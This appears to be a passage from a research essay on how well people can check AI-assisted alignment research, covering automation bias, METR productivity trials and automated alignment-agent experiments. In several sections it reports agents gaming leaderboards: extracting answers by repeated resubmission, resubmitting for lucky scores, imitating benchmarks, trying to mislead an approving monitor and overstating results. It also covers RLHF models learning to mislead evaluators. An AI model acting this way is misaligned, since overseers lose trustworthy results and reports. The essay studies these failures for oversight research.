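The participants in the three recent studies were paid online raters, not alignment researchers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, they completed an average of 18 items in 53 minutes, about three minutes per item. A researcher reviewing an experiment has more knowledge and much more time, can run new tests, and will often be accountable for the result. Experts would probably make more correct judgements on their own, but in Dratsch's mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice.

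The models were also small or medium-sized ones, and stronger models would leave people less to correct.

Shi and colleagues collected unaided and assisted judgements in separate studies, and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect who took part. Some groups were also small, and only 11 people made all the unaided judgements on household robots. But with both kinds of help, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. A difference in general ability between the groups would not produce that pattern. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a better-controlled experiment, which drew separate groups from one pool.

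The answers treated as correct in the deception tasks are also open to doubt. For the office transcripts, Xu and colleagues counted an agent as deceptive only if it completed its secret task, so one that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues checked one case where raters had apparently accepted an error by the AI, and found that the agent had stolen data, as the AI had reported. Such mislabeling would exaggerate over-reliance and could help explain why the AI's confidence seemed unrelated to whether it was right.

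### How the results compare with the predictions

The arithmetic of teams predicts that people who can overrule a more accurate model will do worse than the model alone, unless something shows them when to overrule it. As predicted, people who saw Sonnet's candidates scored 61.7%, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. The fact-checkers did better than their AI because its confidence showed when to rely on people. Bowman and colleagues' participants are the exception, since they did better than a stronger model just by talking with it. However, that model dates from 2022, and the result comes from a handful of people.

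The prediction from medicine was that seeing a model's verdict makes people more accurate on average but less likely to catch its errors. The second half holds in two of the three recent studies, and the third found no clear effect. The first half seems to fail for Sonnet's candidates, but a short calculation shows why. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases:

change in average accuracy = *p* × (gain where the model is right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss where it is wrong)

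With Sonnet's help, people gained 7.3 points on items it got right and lost 16.1 points on items it got wrong. Since Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, the average change was 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or −0.8 points. The average would have risen if Sonnet had been right on more than 69% of items. Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks on which models do poorly.

If the two effects stayed the same size with a model that is right 90% of the time, its advice would raise people's average accuracy by five points. But the model would misjudge 100 out of 1,000 outputs, and people would judge about 21 of those correctly with its advice, compared with 37 without it.

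## How far AI speeds up and carries out alignment research

The raters in the previous section judged material that someone else had prepared. Alignment researchers must first produce the results they judge, and they now use AI for much of that work. If AI greatly speeds up producing results but not judging them, judging will take up a growing share of each project.

### When checking sets the pace

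Engineers know the arithmetic as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a researcher spends eight days writing the code for an experiment, running it and plotting the results, and two days checking whether the results are real.

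| | Producing the result | Checking it | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | 1 |
| AI produces results 10 times as fast | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| AI produces results 100 times as fast | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 10 times as fast, but checking takes longer | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 times as fast, and nobody checks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Going from an AI that is 10 times as fast to one that is 100 times as fast saves less than three quarters of a day, while halving the checking time would save a whole day. The fourth row allows for the fact that someone who did not do the work knows less about it and may need longer to judge it, a problem pilots and plant operators also have. Skipping the checking entirely saves the most time, so a team in a hurry has a strong reason to check less.

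Running several projects at once does not raise the limit. A researcher who spends all their time checking still finishes one project every two days, five times the original rate.

### METR's trials with programmers

The table assumes that the gain from AI is known, but people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

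Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

These programmers knew their projects much better than the models of early 2025 did, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models or unfamiliar code. Their mistaken belief is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work with and without AI and still thought AI had sped them up.

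METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI now seemed to save time, but METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the savings. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR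 had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some participants did other work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task took.

The same reluctance would get in the way of the regular unaided tests that could reveal fading skills.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about how much AI helped them. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work had become. A researcher might use AI to build a polished data display in an hour instead of a week, which is a large gain in speed but adds little value if the project didn't need the display. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording.

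Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public output of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

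It has become hard to find people who will work without AI, so METR's latest experiment compares two models rather than AI with no AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

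This design solves the problem of refusals and gives everybody the same task, but it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. A script's running time is also unusually easy to measure. The participants could see at once whether a change had worked, so they needed little of the checking that takes the researcher in the table two days and limits their progress.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

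METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

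If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation:

1. Better models come partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If the growth in computing power did not accelerate, methods must have improved about two to three times as fast as before.
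2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power).
3. With the same computing power, progress that is two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.
4. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

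Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. This agreement is weak evidence because METR's programmers badly misjudged their own speed-up, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

In Cotra's model, more labour always helps, although less and less, because a team with more time to think can design better experiments and so needs fewer of them. Amdahl's law instead predicts that gains will eventually stop if there is a step that AI cannot speed up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of the pace of research rules out that a shortage of computing power is already holding research back strongly, but not that it will do so later.

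Alignment research would follow Amdahl's law more closely than Cotra's model if people insist on checking the important results themselves. The evidence of a doubling comes from capabilities research, mostly on tasks with clear answers. An alignment team that had to check its results more carefully could fall behind even with the same AI tools.

### Nine agents and an open problem

A company can automate more of the work by letting agents run whole projects. This is easiest when the outcome can be scored, because an agent can then try an idea, check the score and try again without waiting for a person.

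Wen and colleagues chose such a task for their agents in April 2026. A small, weak language model, the teacher, predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A larger model, the student, learned from these predictions, many of which were wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the student to outperform its teacher, and they could not see the correct answers.

The score was the performance gap recovered:

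performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each.

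The agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw a score on the test questions each time. With enough attempts, some will score well by luck, so 0.97 is probably too high. The methods' scores on other kinds of problem are a better indication. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematical problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

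The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates which of the teacher's answers are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the student's judgment. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the detailed report gives it a score of 0.78 on the original task, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the student's judgment too crudely. They tested only one method, so others might have worked, but the result fits their observation that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

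### How the agents cheated

Some of the shortcuts the agents exploited had nothing to do with the research problem. On the mathematical problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest version.

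In the most inventive trick, an agent used the scoring system to work out the correct answers. It changed its answer to one question, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose or fell. It did this for the five questions it was least certain about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in several hundred hours of work. Testing on harder questions from the same field did not reliably expose the tricks, because some of them worked on those questions too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

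People discovered the tricks by reading what the agents did. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. This supports the belief behind OpenAI's 2022 plan that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, at least for work of this kind. Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for their scores.

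### Ten known failures and a stricter test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a larger experiment from August 2026 with stronger protection against cheating. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to stop a small open model from showing one of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents could train the model for about half an hour per attempt and could not train it to imitate a stronger model.

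The agents had three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero.

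Each attempt went through these steps:

1. The agent wrote a short paper on its method, with the reasons for it, the data and the training procedure, but no results.
2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected the method if it used test data or a stronger model's output. Another monitor rejected it if the code and the paper did not match.
3. The system froze the paper, so that the agent could not change its story later, and the agent trained the model.
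4. A separate program tested the trained model on questions that the agent never saw.
5. The score appeared on a leaderboard, together with the frozen paper.

The system froze the papers because someone who already knows the results can easily find a theory that fits them. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. Handing over a trained model instead of a list of answers also prevented the trick of changing one answer at a time. The researchers held back one more benchmark per problem, which the agents' instructions never mentioned.

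The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations.

Petri is the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers had already used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models and with Petri. All the tests are proxies for how a model behaves in real use. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through.

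A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three for its problem.

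The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was another copy of the model it watched and may share its blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases because the agents tended to mention their intentions in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. For a human reviewer, one dishonest attempt in 41 would be the kind of rare event that people tend to miss when they monitor reliable machines.

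### A comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety research and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the research team then carried it out. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

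The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, a fault the researchers might have fixed if they had seen the first result.

The size of the agents' apparent lead also depends on which results one compares. On deception, Anthropic reports that human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85% on average over several runs. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Much of the difference between 20% and 85% therefore comes from comparing average human ideas with the best methods from a long search.

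Chen and colleagues accept this and see the result as an argument for dividing the work. People would build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents found. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. The unfairness of the contest may not matter to a company that wants a working method, because it can afford 150 attempts by an agent more easily than 150 by a person.

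### Does it help if people set the direction?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on this point. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the data more weight. Agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

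In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents given a human idea had to carry it out faithfully before they could develop or abandon it, and they did no better than the agents that chose their own. Giving five agents on the same team five different human ideas did not help either.

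The starting points in the April experiment were deliberately vague and contained hardly any expertise. They mainly kept the agents from all doing the same thing. The ideas in the August experiment did contain expertise, but it made no difference. So assigning directions can help by spreading agents out, but neither experiment shows that an expert's idea about which method will work is better than the agents' own.

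Spreading the agents out may have stopped helping because the August problems had good published solutions. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and agents lose little by converging on a method that works. Training a student to surpass its teacher was a more open problem, and the obvious ideas did not get far on it. The August agents were also newer models, and they began with a survey of the literature. A single sycophancy run without the survey closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

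The survey also limits what the August result shows, because both groups of agents read the same human-written literature. Chen and colleagues note that their experiment tests only whether it helps for a person to pick a human idea for the agent to start with, not whether human ideas help.

In April, agents given more detailed instructions that fixed the order of their work (propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, and so on) did worse than agents that organised their own work, because they rushed into full experiments without first running small tests of their assumptions. These findings come from development runs, not a full experiment.

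### From small models to Claude

The April method had failed to improve a commercial model. In August, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

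This is closer to what companies plan to do, which is to have each model help align a stronger successor. But the researchers judged the agent by the same kind of Petri score that it was optimising. That score covered only the ten known kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's normal training has to cover many others.

Chen and colleagues also worry that slow tests could hold back alignment research. Their agents could make hundreds of attempts because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an agent works on something for days. If each attempt took a week to test, 150 attempts by five agents in parallel would take 30 weeks. By Amdahl's law, the wait for test results would then limit the overall speedup, even if nobody had to check them. Capabilities research gets its feedback sooner, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind.

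### Research without a score

Much of alignment research has no benchmark score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two general AI research questions that also lacked one. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not find the answers online. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's write-up as if it were a conference submission.

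They rejected both papers clearly, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But the agents then tested their hypotheses on small data sets, some of them artificial, and presented the negative results as real findings.

In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It finished with hours left and less than half its model budget spent. It sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, as the instructions required. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper rather than designing a better experiment.

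These agents therefore had plenty of useful criticism, but no numerical score that rose when they did something right. They used the same model that produced winning methods in the August study, so the model cannot explain the difference in results, although the software around it was different.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept both points but consider the papers too poor for bias to matter.

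Having a score to improve is not always enough for AI to match human research. In Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Without knowledge of the human method, and after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already learned of the human method, did better but did not fully succeed.

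Improvement was measurable in Epoch AI's task too, so something else must explain the difference from Anthropic's experiments. In August, the agents mostly refined techniques they had found in the literature, whereas Epoch AI's task required a technique that the literature did not contain. In April, the agents did find unusual methods for an open problem, but nine of them shared their results over 800 hours of work. The evidence fits the view that agents are good at exploring variations on known ideas and less reliable at finding new ones, though three experiments with different models and budgets cannot establish this.

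Because the write-ups are exaggerated, a reviewer who reads only the paper would overestimate what the agent achieved. Freezing the description of a method in advance would not prevent this, since the agent can still exaggerate when it interprets the results. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by having a separate program report the scores, but this is not possible when the result is an argument.

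### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers often say that models lack research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Kirgis and colleagues' agents seemed to lack it. Wen and colleagues doubt that it is essential, since agents that can try many ideas using few resources may find good ones without it. That approach also requires results that are easy to interpret.

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. But METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

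### The comparison with chess

Chess engines took over parts of the work from people in a certain order. The table compares that order with what the experiments above found for AI research.

| Job | Chess | AI research by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a step | Engines calculated lines for players from the first advanced match | Agents did all the engineering, even in the projects that failed |
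| Choosing the next step | Human choices of moves gradually lost their value | Agents chose their own experiments successfully on Anthropic's scored tasks, but not on open-ended questions |
| Setting the direction | Preparing openings was among people's last visible advantages | Different starting points helped in April, but experts' ideas did not help in August |
| Deciding what counts as success | The rules settle it | People chose the problems and built the tests |

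The order looks similar so far, but the research column mixes models from different months and different kinds of tasks. The change has also been much faster than in chess, where the benefit of human help took roughly two decades to go from clear to hard to detect. METR's programmers were still slower with AI as recently as early 2025.

No one in these studies has run the research equivalent of a freestyle chess tournament. The closest is August's comparison of runs with and without a human idea, but the human supplied only the starting idea and did not intervene afterward. Chess teams got much of their advantage from later interventions, when a player noticed that the engine was analyzing the wrong moves. A fair test would give the same problem and the same computing power to agents working alone and to agents with a researcher who can intervene throughout. METR's pilot kept people involved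 for all eight hours, but it compared two models, not teams with agents working alone.

The last row of the table has no counterpart in the history of chess teams, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Wen and colleagues expect that designing evaluations will become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. Their own experience shows how hard this is, since they worked hard to make their evaluation resistant to cheating and the agents still found tricks that none of them had foreseen.

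## Why alignment research is harder to check than a diagnosis or a chess move

A chess player who follows a bad suggestion usually finds out before the game ends, but researchers who wrongly conclude that a model is safe may find out only after its release, or never. The older studies could count people's mistakes because somebody eventually knew the right answer. Their participants had also learned their work mostly by seeing how their decisions turned out.

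### Four fields compared

| | How soon errors show | Is there a true answer? | Cost of the first failure | Did anyone shape the machine's output to win approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Usually within the game | Yes, the rules decide who won | One game | No, engines learn to win |
| Aviation | Usually within minutes | Yes, the aircraft has a real speed and position | Up to hundreds of lives, after which investigators look for the cause | No |
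| Medicine | Days to years | Usually, though some conditions have no definitive test | Usually one patient | Not for image classifiers, partly for chatbots |
| Alignment research | Hours for a bug, perhaps never for a wrong conclusion about safety | Yes for code and test scores, but not in advance for how a future model will behave | Possibly a catastrophe | Partly, since companies train language models on people's ratings |

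The findings on attention should carry over best, because a reviewer with other work to do will neglect to check a usually reliable agent whether or not anyone learns the right answer. Findings that depend on feedback carry over less well, because a reviewer who never sees outcomes can't learn when to overrule the machine. The medical results may be too optimistic, since nobody had trained the X-ray classifiers to persuade radiologists. Earlier researchers also assumed that machines had no aims of their own.

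### When experts can trust their intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's judgement. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is happening, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who chose good plans without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed.

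Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions feel the same as right ones.

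The same person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Alignment researchers are probably similar. Someone who has seen hundreds of training runs, and learned within a day what was wrong with each, can develop a good sense of when a run has failed. Nobody has had that kind of practice at judging whether reassuring test results mean that a much more capable model will behave well.

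Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. A reviewer whose ratings are used to train an agent could be misled in a similar way, because the agent's reports would look better to that reviewer each month whether or not the research had improved.

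These conditions concern intuitive judgment, and a researcher can also calculate or run another test. But someone still has to decide which test would settle the question and whether it did.

### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could fail badly even if no agent is trying to undermine it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. They assume that the first agents are not scheming, and they set aside the possibility that the research fails and everyone knows it. The argument then runs as follows:

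1. The research has to end in an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. The estimate must be well calibrated, and low enough to justify using the model.
2. Arriving at this estimate involves fuzzy tasks, and on some of them human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement will make mistakes that human reviewers also miss. These will be harder to find than the mistakes in people's own research.
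4. Even if each study is sound, whoever combines them may become overconfident, because the studies can be wrong for the same reasons.
5. Other sciences correct their errors over time, but here a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks is a matter of degree, and fuzzy tasks are not always hard to supervise. Nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus, yet people recognise buses reliably. Judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one is also a fuzzy task, but people can't do it reliably.

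Such tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research, where a benchmark usually measures something close to what the developer wants. Alignment researchers can't safely test an advanced model by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much that reveals about what the model would do. Even work that seems clear-cut requires such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

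Much of the argument depends on the fifth premise. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could be wrong for decades without causing a catastrophe. Alignment researchers can be too, while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is about the first model for which that is no longer true.

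### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers look for the mistakes that people make. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and leave that name visible to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not check for it. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model could recognize a test from wording that looks neutral to a person.

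Anyone can fix the file name once somebody points it out. The hard part is thinking of the problem, and reviewers could keep a list of such faults as they find them. Bowkis and colleagues support this premise with examples but don't measure how often reviewers miss unfamiliar errors. The difference between people and machines also helps, since it let people correct more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini could in the routing experiments.

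### Training for approval

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook some kind of mistake, the training doesn't discourage it and may encourage it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's errors harder to detect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

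For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Change in how often evaluators approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
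|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate after the training. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The models had become more persuasive. The story model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and stopped contradicting itself. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote, whereas before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

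The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% on a model with a planted fault, where guessing would score 50%, but did barely better than guessing on the model trained for approval. People or tools that practise on planted faults may therefore be poorly prepared for faults that arise on their own.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the program cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, although the average story had about 5,000. The model therefore usually lacked the text it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only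 for sounding right. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version with the general reward model by using the full stories, a newer model that could read them, and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower, but it did not fall during training as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

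Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the repaired model would still mislead people. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, though they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they had hidden the story from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long sources.

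The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they show what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check an answer against its source. Someone who rates an agent's research from the write-up alone is in much the same position. Unlike the story model, however, the agent has the evidence and could earn approval by reporting it correctly. The critics accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has already caused such problems in commercial systems.

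### Agents that work for a judge's score

Agents can also pursue approval during a project, without further training. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 report from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on a task for up to about 16 hours and saw their scores on a leaderboard.

In the fuzziest task, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. A language model graded each draft. The agents soon worked out that the grades varied by chance, and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to do proper research instead, but they kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. The same thing happened in a second run with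 a different model. The task may have encouraged this, since it asked for only one side of an argument.

In another run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training would not remove it. This run went much better because the agents could not rely on the score. Their first attempts already reached the maximum, so they devised harder tests and found a method that worked. A repeat of the run went the same way. Agents can therefore do good research without a usable score, at least where they can easily build a stricter test.

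The human researchers misjudged some of these runs. One reported that a run had gone well, although an agent in it had submitted ten or more near-copies to exploit chance variation in the score. Another dismissed a run that contained some real research. The agents' descriptions also became harder to follow as they worked. One agent explained that a result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

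### Twenty studies that count as two

Bowkis and colleagues' fourth premise would hold even if every study were done honestly and competently. Agents that are copies of one model share its training and blind spots, reviewers share human biases, and studies share methods and assumptions. A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters.

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *r*. Then:

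variance of their average = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The average of *m* independent studies has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 20 studies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Number of studies | Worth if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.9 |
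|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the results of studies have a correlation of *r* with each other, the studies never provide more evidence than 1 / *r* independent ones, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, agents that produce 1,000 studies instead of 20 add almost no evidence. Nobody has measured the correlation between alignment studies, so 0.5 is only an illustration. In the routing experiments described earlier, the results of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the two models equivalent to 1.25 independent judges.

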